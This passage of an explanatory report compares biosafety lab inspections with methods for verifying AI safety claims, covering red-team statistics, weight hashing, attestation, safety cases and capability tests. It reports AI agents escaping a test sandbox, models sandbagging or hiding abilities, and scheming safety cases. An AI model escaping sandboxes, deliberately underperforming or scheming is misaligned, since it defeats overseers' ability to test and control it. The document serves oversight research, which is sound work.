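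The inspectors hold an opening briefing and tour the laboratory with an escort. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, they ask to speak to the most knowledgeable member of staff on each subject. This quickly gets them accurate answers about the laboratory's systems, but it reveals less about what the newest technician knows, even though that technician may be the one handling the cultures at night.

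### What a tick on the checklist confirms

Federal Select Agent Program inspectors use standard checklists for biosafety, security, incident response, training and records, and separate ones for particular agents. The program explains in *Preparing for Inspection* that it bases the checklists on the regulations and on national standards such as the biosafety manual.

In the Federal Select Agent Program's BSL-3 checklist, almost every yearly item begins "The entity performs and documents", where the entity is the organisation under inspection. The inspector marks each item yes, no or not applicable. Suppose a technician holds a smoke tube at the laboratory door in March, sees the smoke drift inward, and signs a form. An inspector reads the form in October and marks yes. The mark confirms that the laboratory has a signed record of a test. It is evidence about the airflow in October only if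 the technician did the test properly and nothing has changed since.

Inspectors can act on what they observe as well as on records. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a guide to how it treats faults, gives examples of problems that can lead to an immediate order to stop. They include a cabinet whose certificate or observed airflow doesn't confirm that it contains the agent, and a BSL-3 laboratory without inward airflow. An inspector who sees smoke blowing out of the laboratory door can therefore act on it, but the yearly checklist doesn't require her to bring smoke to test the airflow.

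She can also make a record harder to falsify by comparing it with something the laboratory did not write. For example, she can match each cabinet to its contractor's certificate and check a fan test report against the automation system's pressure log for that day. These comparisons can reveal a forged or careless record, but not a leak that an honest test missed.

The laboratory must also inspect itself. Each year, the Responsible Official must ensure that every registered space where the organisation stores or uses select agents is inspected, document the results and correct any deficiencies, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Entity Internal Inspection* (2018). The program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* allows the official to use the program's own checklists. A well-run laboratory can therefore find most of its faults before the federal team arrives, but if both inspections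 use the same checklists, they may miss the same faults.

Inventory checks are the most exact part of an inspection. Each record should give the strain, its source and the date the laboratory acquired it. When a lead scientist leaves, the laboratory must count everything that person held. But an unchanged vial count is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because bacteria multiply and a thief could take a trace of one culture and grow more elsewhere. Careful records of quantity are more useful to an inspector for toxins, which do not reproduce.

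Less of the written material covers observed work. The program's examples of faults include not following the procedure for putting on or taking off protective equipment, and running aerosol-generating equipment outside a cabinet or other primary barrier. An inspector can see either fault directly, but only during the visit and only in staff who know she is there. An unannounced visit gives staff less time to rehearse, but they still know the inspectors are there because an escort accompanies them.

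### How the program grades faults

Inspectors report every departure from the regulations, and the program rates the severity of each one. Its published scale has three grades, according to an archived copy from 2020.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the organisation needs systemic improvement | Select agents in an unregistered room; access by someone without security approval; an inventory too inaccurate to account for the material |
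| Moderate | A potential threat that is likely to affect safety or security if the laboratory does not correct it | Centrifuges without adequate safety cups; no yearly inspection by the laboratory itself; an evacuation procedure missing from the emergency plan |
| Low | Unlikely to pose an immediate threat, but below safe and secure practice | Inadequate warning signs; no annual review of a plan; copying errors in the inventory |

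The grade depends partly on how extensive a fault is. A copying error in an inventory is graded low, missing details such as strain and source are graded moderate, and an inventory that nobody can reconcile with the freezer's contents is graded serious. Repeated low-grade faults can also lead to enforcement.

An organisation normally has 30 days to correct its faults. If its problems are serious and systemic, it may volunteer for a corrective action plan, in which the program agrees deadlines with it and follows its progress. If there is an urgent danger, the program can order an immediate stop to one activity, one scientist's work or the use of one room. It can also suspend all or part of a registration or, as a last resort, revoke it. A suspended laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage but not work with them. The program can refer cases to other agencies for fines, and suspected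 crimes to the FBI.

In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations. Two organisations were on corrective action plans, one of them new that year, and the program referred one other case for possible penalties over inventory and record-keeping. It also referred 14 security matters to the FBI, nine of which concerned lost biological agents.

In its annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program concludes that most registered organisations comply, citing "the small number of compliance issues", but the report does not count findings by severity. A laboratory that corrected twenty moderate faults within 30 days would not appear in the enforcement figures, so few suspensions could mean that laboratories work well, that they repair faults quickly, or that inspectors miss things. In 2015 an internal CDC review recommended releasing more informative totals of inspection findings, because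 usually only the inspected organisation saw its report. The program has since published its severity scale. Publishing the number of findings at each grade as well would let outsiders judge the compliance claim.

### What the timeliness figures measure

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes how long it takes to issue inspection reports. It aims to send each final report within 30 business days, counting from the Monday after the inspection. In 2025 it issued 164 reports, and 144 of them (88%) met the target. The average was 19 business days. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed a lapse in federal funding from 1 October to 12 November and took 38 to 57 business days. The other was one day late.

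Before this lapse, the program had sent every report on time from 2022 to 2024, including all 197 in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. In 2015, CDC reviewers found that 20 to 30% of the agency's final reports missed the target.

Inspectors appear to have carried out fewer inspections in 2025, 169 against 196 the year before. The 164 reports include seven on inspections from 2024 and leave out twelve inspections from December 2025 that still had no report at the end of the year (164 − 7 + 12 = 169). The funding lapse may explain part of the drop.

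A laboratory needs to learn quickly about faults it has to fix, particularly when the danger is immediate. In those cases the program sends a separate notice within 10 business days. It sent two in 2025, one after four business days and the other after eight. But a prompt report is not evidence that the inspectors found the right faults, since a team that overlooks a broken interlock has less to write and may well finish sooner.

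To measure the quality of its inspections, the program could send a second team to the same laboratory and compare the findings. There is reason to expect differences, because some laboratories told the CDC's reviewers in 2015 that inspectors varied in their skills and approach. The reviewers recommended that the CDC identify the checklist items that inspectors could answer with a number, then concentrate training on the items that needed judgement. Inspectors' opinions of whether staff work carefully will vary more than their counts of certificates, but may be more useful.

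### Releases and exposures

The law requires anyone who holds a select agent, registered or not, to report thefts, losses and releases. A loss is a failure to account for an agent. A release is an occupational exposure or an escape past the primary barrier, so a needle stick counts as well as an escape into a city. The CDC's reviewers complained in 2015 that people used "release" both for a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and for anthrax spores getting out of a building.

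In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. It agreed with the reporting organisations that 42 of the releases carried little or no risk to workers. The other 231 involved occupational exposure. In seven of those, the organisation decided that nobody needed medical follow-up. In the other 224, 945 people received follow-up, from symptom checks to antibiotics. Nobody fell ill. In 2023 the program received 215 reports of releases and said that one exposure caused illness.

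Most of these people worked where the program does not inspect:

| | Registered organisations | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Release reports, 2024 | 83 | 190 |
| People given medical follow-up | 69 | 876 |
| Release reports, 2020 | 69 | 89 |

The figures for 2020 come from an official report that the Federal Select Agent Program had to disclose under freedom of information law. About 93% of the people who received follow-up in 2024 worked in unregistered laboratories. The program's list of typical causes suggests this is because staff in a diagnostic laboratory may open a sample on an ordinary bench and learn that it contained a select agent only after several colleagues have shared the room. Unregistered laboratories also account for 101 of the increase of 115 reports between 2020 and 2024. More samples, better tests or greater willingness to report could each explain the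 rise, so it is poor evidence that laboratories became less safe.

The program states that since it began in 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no one in the general public has reportedly fallen ill, because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That is a good record for the worst outcomes, but exposures are harder to count because a worker may not notice one. In an earlier official report, the CDC described 46 reports of possible releases. Investigators confirmed five of them, which came to light because seven laboratory workers fell ill. Three had handled a virulent strain of *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, after someone misidentified it. An inspector comparing vials with the inventory would probably have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the identification.

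### How much is human error?

The share of accidents attributed to human error depends heavily on who classifies them. Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity analyst, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that human error caused about two-thirds to four-fifths of the incidents that potentially exposed workers in BSL-3 laboratories. He took the two figures from incident reports to the Federal Select Agent Program and the National Institutes of Health.

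In the program's report on 2020, the share of losses due to human error depends heavily on how the losses are labelled. The report lists 13 losses of select agents. Four have the cause "human error in accounting for materials", and the other nine are samples that someone destroyed by mistake. Counting only the first label gives 4 out of 13, or 31%, while counting every mistake by a person gives all 13.

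Exposures raise the same difficulty. The program's examples of causes are animal bites and scratches, equipment failures, spills, problems with protective equipment, needle sticks and open-bench work on samples that later proved dangerous. These describe what happened, and most could be classed as human error or not. A worker who pricks a finger has made a slip, but the laboratory may have bought needles without a safety guard or given one person the work of two. The 2024 annual report does not list the number of releases for each cause.

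If human error caused a high share of laboratory accidents, inspectors would have a stronger reason to watch people work, since even perfect filters don't prevent needle sticks. A high share would not show that filters matter less, because the accidents that a working cabinet prevented are not counted.

### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics of inspection by checklist argue that laboratories learn to produce the documents inspectors will ask for, and that filing them takes time away from making the work safer. The program's own guidance gives this some support. The program advises organisations to use consistent file names, upload certificates throughout the year and keep a spreadsheet of what they have uploaded. This is sensible advice for a busy official, but it also shows how much of the preparation consists of documents.

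In 2015, the CDC's reviewers found that select agent laboratories had no standard way to identify their riskiest activities, and they acknowledged gaps in understanding how best to strengthen biosafety. An inspector who doesn't know which activities are riskiest may give an unsigned form as much attention as a dangerous procedure. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, similarly found that inspections might not target the highest-risk activities, partly because the select agent program had not formally assessed which those were. It also found that the program was not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the program, also run select agent laboratories.

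The program commissioned Sandia National Laboratories' *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), a review of risk assessment. The researchers studied the literature, interviewed program staff and regulated organisations, and convened an expert panel. They also looked at how other countries and industries oversee serious hazards, including nuclear materials, aviation and offshore drilling, for methods the program might adopt. Such a review can suggest better ways to inspect, but it cannot show which system prevents infections without comparing accident rates under each.

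The program has answered the criticism mostly by changing its practice. Its severity scale ranks many purely clerical faults lowest, and it uses complexity scores to inspect organisations with riskier work more often. It also presents hybrid inspections as a remedy, because a team that reads the records beforehand can concentrate on operations when it arrives. That argument is reasonable for hybrid visits, but it does not apply to inspections that only review records.

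Paperwork is worth inspecting too, because a laboratory without records of who entered a room or what it keeps in a freezer will struggle to investigate an accident, and missing records are often the first visible sign of neglect. How well missing records predict accidents has to be tested with data. The CDC's reviewers recommended looking for associations between inspection findings and risk, and then testing a scoring method on the results. That would take several years of data. Registered organisations had about 41 releases with occupational exposure in 2024. Suppose half the organisations had a moderate or serious finding, and that these had exposures 1.5 times as often as the rest. The 41 cases would then split roughly 25 to 16, a gap of about 8, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6, the square root of 41. Over five years the expected gap would grow to 41 and the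 typical chance gap only to 14, which would be enough to tell whether the findings predict exposures.

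## What a test can prove about a leak, a capability or a defence

A clean scan of a HEPA filter shows that the filter had no leak above the limit on that day, because the probe covers all of it. The result also applies to the particles in daily use, because a hole that lets the test's oil droplets through will let through the same proportion of other particles of the same size, whatever they carry.

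An AI model might meet an unlimited range of prompts, tools and users, and a tester can try only some of them, a limited number of times. No known law lets the tester predict the answer to one prompt from the answer to another. If the model breaks into a test server once, and the server's logs record the break-in, the model can do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have phrased the task badly or stopped too early.

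Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the difference between what a success and a failure prove using a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is if the model has an ability with how probable it is if the model lacks it. Suppose a test wrongly reports success for one incapable model in a hundred. A repeatable success then multiplies by 100 the odds that the model has the ability. A failure hardly changes the odds if a capable model shows the ability only rarely, because it would usually fail too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

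### What 300 failures are worth

A run of failures can still put a ceiling on how often a model succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 attempts,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing 300 attempts in a row. After 300 attempts with no success, 1% is therefore the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A 1% rate would still give 10,000 successes in a million attempts, so the bound is of little use for judging rare events on a large scale. To lower it to one in a million, a tester would need about three million failures in a row.

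Kaur calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would produce none at all in a test:

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
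| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets examined has 2,100 items, and AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a harm that would occur once in a hundred attempts, but almost no evidence against one that would occur once in 10,000. These rates are assumptions, because nobody has good measurements of how often current models give catastrophic help.

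The table also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true of test sets. Testers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 attempts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, not an exact bound.

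A report can also be unclear about what it counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore could not calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that would have mattered to users.

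Even a correct bound covers only attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most users aren't attackers, so this doesn't show that the prompts are a poor imitation of real attacks, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

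### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the last attempt is no better informed than the first. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards reads each refusal and adjusts the next request. A filter that leaks 0.01% of its air goes on leaking 0.01%, because the particles don't adapt. But an attacker who finds a gap in a safeguard can send every later request through it and tell other people where it is. A weakness that shows up once in 10,000 random prompts may then work almost every time until the developer fixes it.

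If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A developer that reports "no successes in 100 attempts" after such a campaign has overstated its sample size a hundredfold.

One skilled campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. It would be nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. In Kaur's example, a fixed test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. A team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones would learn very little from failing, even though it is just as successful against unsafe models.

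Teams usually measure those percentages with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, on which they try their methods first. A filter technician similarly measures the mist upstream of the filter, because a clean reading downstream doesn't show that the filter works if no mist reached it. Developers often have suitable models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish the results. A control also misleads if the model under test recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

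How much an attacker gains by persisting depends on the consequences of failing. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for a four-step task, using a published test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 models. Testers started the model from a prepared position at the beginning of each step, ten times per step, and all 40 runs failed.

If each step had the same success rate, a rate of 8.8% would produce 40 failures in a row only 2.5% of the time. So 8.8% per step is the highest rate that the record leaves open at 97.5% confidence. What that means for the whole task depends on the rules:

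- **Each failure sends the agent back to the start.** It must get all four steps right in a row, which has a chance of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%, from any given start. The agent could make 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one, and its chance of finishing would stay below 1%. A more exact calculation by computer raises this to 185.
- **The agent keeps every step it has passed.** It needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% for just 10 attempts. By 100 attempts, a success rate of 8.8% per step gives it a 98% chance.

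The same 40 failures therefore support a claim about 169 attempts under the first rule, but only 10 under the second. The first rule better fits a thief who must start again after each alarm, and the second better fits an intruder who can save files and return next week.

Both results assume that the chance of passing a step never rises above the rate in the test, whatever the agent has already seen. This assumption fails if the agent learns, or if one hidden factor affects success at several steps. Suppose 8.8% of attackers know a trick that works at every step, and the rest know nothing useful. Testing each step with a fresh attacker would still give a success rate of 8.8%, but 8.8% of attackers would finish the whole task instead of 0.006%. Two HEPA filters in series have the same weakness if one burst of moisture can ruin both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also warn that the prepared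 starting positions may differ from those an agent would reach by itself, and their test cannot check for that.

### Identifying the weights and the software

A computer can check some other claims about an AI system by exact comparison. The simplest is that the model in use is the one the developer tested.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which are always the same for the same file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If an evaluator records the hash of a model's weights on the day of the test, an inspector can hash the weights on the company's servers six months later and compare the two. If the hashes match, the weights are identical.

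If the hashes of two sets of weights differ, the inspector knows that something changed but not whether the change matters. A developer that rounds the weights to save memory gets a new hash, and so does one that trains the model further on virology papers. A hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a company could safely publish one. If Anthropic had printed a hash next to the label "Model 2" in its August Risk Report, an inspector with access to the weights could have confirmed which model the label referred to.

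Finding a matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the processors are running it, because someone could swap the weights between the check and their use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking the weights on the same graphics processor that runs the model, inside an area that the hardware protects. The design builds on Intel's existing security features, but it is a research proposal.

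The model's behaviour also depends on the surrounding software, such as its classifiers and instructions. To confirm which software is running on a machine that she cannot open, an inspector could use remote attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. As the protected area starts up, the processor hashes each piece of code and data that it loads and combines the hashes into one measurement.
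2. The inspector sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

A match is good evidence that the machine started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of this evidence depends on how well the chip is protected, whether the list of approved software is up to date and whether the manufacturer can be trusted. A company could load the approved classifier and still send some users' requests to another machine that doesn't have it.

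The technology is already common outside AI regulation. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use protected areas for fingerprints and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers with confidential data. Nvidia built one into its H100 AI chip. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could depend on it.

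An auditor with complete logs of the software and data can use attestation signatures to confirm that a computation ran as claimed, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but the signatures don't stop anyone from running something else. An inspector also has to know about every machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with checks between countries that may not trust each other, suggests having each chip request a signed certificate from its neighbours, so that an undeclared machine would stand out.

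Much of this still depends on the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

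### Who can reach the weights

An inspector can get definite answers to some questions about who can access a model's weights. She can ask for a list of every account that has permission to read the files and compare it with the staff roster. She can also try to open the files from an account that shouldn't have access, and check the access log for names that don't belong.

The access lists cover only the routes the company knows about. Backups, test copies and the administrators who control the permissions all need separate checks. A stolen copy also leaves the original in place, so finding every file where it should be doesn't rule out theft, just as finding the right number of vials in a freezer doesn't. A log may show the theft, unless the thief could edit it.

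Weights are hardest to protect while the model is in use, because a machine must hold them in usable form to answer a user, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them. Trusted execution environments help, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that their makers did not design them to withstand sustained attacks by states and other highly capable groups. The agenda calls for a secure weight module, a tamper-proof device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside, with only a narrow connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. If such a module were built, an inspector could examine one device and one connection instead of a whole data centre.

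*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that hardware should prevent cloning, in which someone copies an entire protected system and runs the copy elsewhere. An attestation report from a perfect clone might look just like one from the original.

### Testing a sandbox for leaks

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems, and is the closest thing in AI to a sealed room. In the basic leak test, the tester tries to contact an internet server she controls from inside the sandbox, then checks whether anything arrives. A single message proves a leak, and if nothing arrives, the routes she tried are closed.

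In a pressure-decay test, air escapes through every hole in the room, including holes that nobody suspected, and a single gauge registers the total. A network test checks only one route at a time. An inspector could come closer to covering every route by recording all the traffic on the cables that leave the building, or by confirming that there are no such cables. Recording could still miss a leak, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns, someone could hide a model's weights inside output that looks harmless.

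After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, keeping a few for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. It then used a large amount of computing power to have AI agents search for weaknesses. The agents found some limited form of internet access through almost every remaining service, according to an OpenAI post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An inspector who had read the list of approved connections before this search would have seen a short, sensible list, with no sign that most of the connections leaked.

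OpenAI says it patched the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, this combines sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers around the whole cluster. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to get out of this environment.

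OpenAI's account of the leaks in its own system is fairly credible because the company published them itself. Outsiders have less reason to accept that the repairs worked, because the company also did the search, the repair and the retest. A visiting inspector could confirm that the network barriers exist and repeat some of the attacks. But failing to find another route would not prove that none remains, just as failing to elicit an ability from a model does not prove that the model lacks it, though the space to search for routes is much smaller. Removing a connection gives her stronger evidence than securing it, because a removed connection needs no further testing.

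### A known model with unknown abilities

If all these checks succeed, an inspector knows exactly which weights and software are running on machines without internet access, but she still knows nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. An inspector who identifies a familiar pathogen can look up its record of human infections, but a model's hash leads to no such record. The same weights may also do more once someone supplies better tools.

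If a matching hash confirms that the deployed model is the one that was tested, the test results apply to it too. For example, if 300 independent failed attempts put a ceiling of 1% on the success rate, the same ceiling holds for the deployed model under the same test conditions. Researchers have also used protected hardware to issue signed records of a model's test scores, some of them on safety. Such a record can show whether a company ran a test and got the score it reports, but not whether the test was well designed.

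A changed hash is also a useful warning that an audit finding may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Weights and software versions are among the few conditions that a machine can check every hour.

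### Arguing for an acceptable risk

An inspector can say something useful about a model's dangerous abilities even though no test can prove that the model lacks them. Engineers seldom prove an absence either. A HEPA filter may let through 0.03% of particles, and BSL-3 laboratories work with it because that leakage is low enough when combined with the protection from the cabinet, the airflow and the staff's precautions.

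Engineers in other dangerous industries make this kind of judgement in a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, which does not require proof that harm is impossible.

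A weak bound on one barrier can be useful in an argument that combines several. Suppose testing leaves open a 1% chance that any one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon. Up to ten would succeed. If account monitoring stops nine in ten of those before the user learns anything important, at most one remains, and that person still needs materials and laboratory skill. Each number needs its own evidence. Multiplying them also assumes that the barriers fail independently, but an attacker who can get past the safeguards may also know how to avoid the monitoring.

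Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and its tests indicated that Gemini lacked them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the argument, with little input from the company.

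The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks in question, but only weak support to the more important claim that it would lack them in real use. They also criticized the reasoning that a model needs expert stealth to do severe harm. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. This required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. A model might therefore do severe harm even if tests show that it lacks expert stealth.

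These reviewers set out to find reasons why the system might be unsafe, a method they recommend for countering a developer's bias, so their verdict is one-sided. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research, but their objection to the tests applies either way. They argue that tests that only observe a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes decision, and that a company would also need evidence about its own procedures and organisation.

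It is hard to put a number on how confident a reader should be in the conclusion of such an argument. Barrett, Fox and Krook tried to do so in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), for a claim that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult, but the attempt exposed ways to improve the case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

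Another kind of case does not rely on measuring a model's abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example about an AI agent that writes code and whose workspace contains people and physical safeguards. If the agent could deliberately fail its tests, nobody could measure the error in any statement about its abilities. The example therefore relies on physical safeguards and checks on the code the agent produces, which should work however capable the agent is. An inspector could examine these controls much as she would examine a cabinet. The example leaves out deliberate misuse by people, which is a large omission for a model with many users.

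Each control needs its own argument that it works regardless of a model's ability. A machine guard that physically limits how far a robot arm can move will probably hold for any model that controls the arm. Escaping a sandbox, however, depends on skill, so OpenAI has its strongest models attack its sandboxes. If they found no way out, that result would cover only attackers of about the same strength, and OpenAI would have to repeat the search for each stronger model.

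## Testing what an AI model can do

An argument that a model is safe enough usually depends on an estimate of what the model can do. Testers make that estimate by giving the model tasks and scoring its attempts. A failure is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, and even weaker if the testers set the model up badly.

### How a capability test works

A tester starts with a threat, such as an amateur trying to make a weapon or an intruder trying to take over a company's network, and picks tasks that resemble parts of it. The tasks may be written questions about virology, a simulated network to attack, or a conversation in which a specialist plays the amateur. The model attempts each task, usually several times. The tester scores the attempts and compares the result with a threshold, an earlier model's result, or the results of people who did the same tasks.

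At least six of the tester's choices can change the score while the model's weights or underlying abilities stay much the same:

| Choice | What the tester decides | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to word the task, and whether to add advice or worked examples | Vague instructions can make a capable model fail |
| Scaffold | Which tools and what kind of memory the model gets | A model that cannot keep notes may lose track of a long task |
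| Computing budget | How much work the model may do before the test stops | A low limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded |
| Extra training | Whether to test the released model or a copy trained to refuse less, or to do the task better | A refusal scores zero even if the model knows the answer |
| Number of attempts | How many tries to allow, and whether to report the average or the best | The best of ten tries is usually better than the average |
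| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how to treat attempts that break the rules | Lenient scoring raises the result and strict scoring lowers it |

Repeated attempts make a rare success much more likely. A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is more relevant to an intruder, because she knows whether she got into the server, while the 10% figure is more relevant to a user who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

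Developers often test a "helpful-only" copy of a model, which has had less safety training, so that refusals don't lead them to underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree". An outsider with an ordinary account has neither, so she tests the model and its safeguards together.

### Larger budgets

Cheap additions can make a finished model much more capable. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed such additions and compared each one with the extra training computation that would have given the same gain. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

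The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how the token limit in a test affects a model's results in a March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The institute's researchers simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. They ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different token limits.

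Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Multiplying the budget by the same factor added roughly the same amount each time, and the researchers saw no plateau. This gain took more money but no extra skill from the person running the test. Newer models also did better on the same budget: with 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

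An inspector would learn more from scores at several budgets than from one score. If the scores stop rising as the budget grows, more spending probably won't help. If they are still rising at the largest budget, a score such as 9.8 steps is a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because an attacker willing to spend more could expect to get further.

A developer can also offer the same weights with different amounts of computing. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing in parallel. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro version, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. An inspector could not tell the two apart from a hash of the weights, so a test record also needs to state the amount of computing used.

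### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

To find out whether testers can bring out a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for the 2024 paper *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training each one to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore each model's full ability without the password.

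Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the answers, often worked too. But training was unreliable when good examples were unavailable, for instance because the model was better at the task than the people demonstrating it.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid models' abilities more thoroughly. Careful prompting still recovered these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but for writing code, only further training recovered them in the more strongly protected models.

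The UK AI Security Institute then tested whether a team could tell which models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Prompting the models in different ways did not reliably restore their full ability, but training on a single correct demonstration did so every time. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

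These experiments give outside testers a good reason to ask permission to train a copy of the model, because testers who can only send prompts cannot use the method that worked best. But for the most dangerous abilities, a correct demonstration may not exist or may be too hazardous to write down. The researchers also planted the hidden abilities themselves, and a model that had learned to hide an ability on its own might respond differently.

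### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

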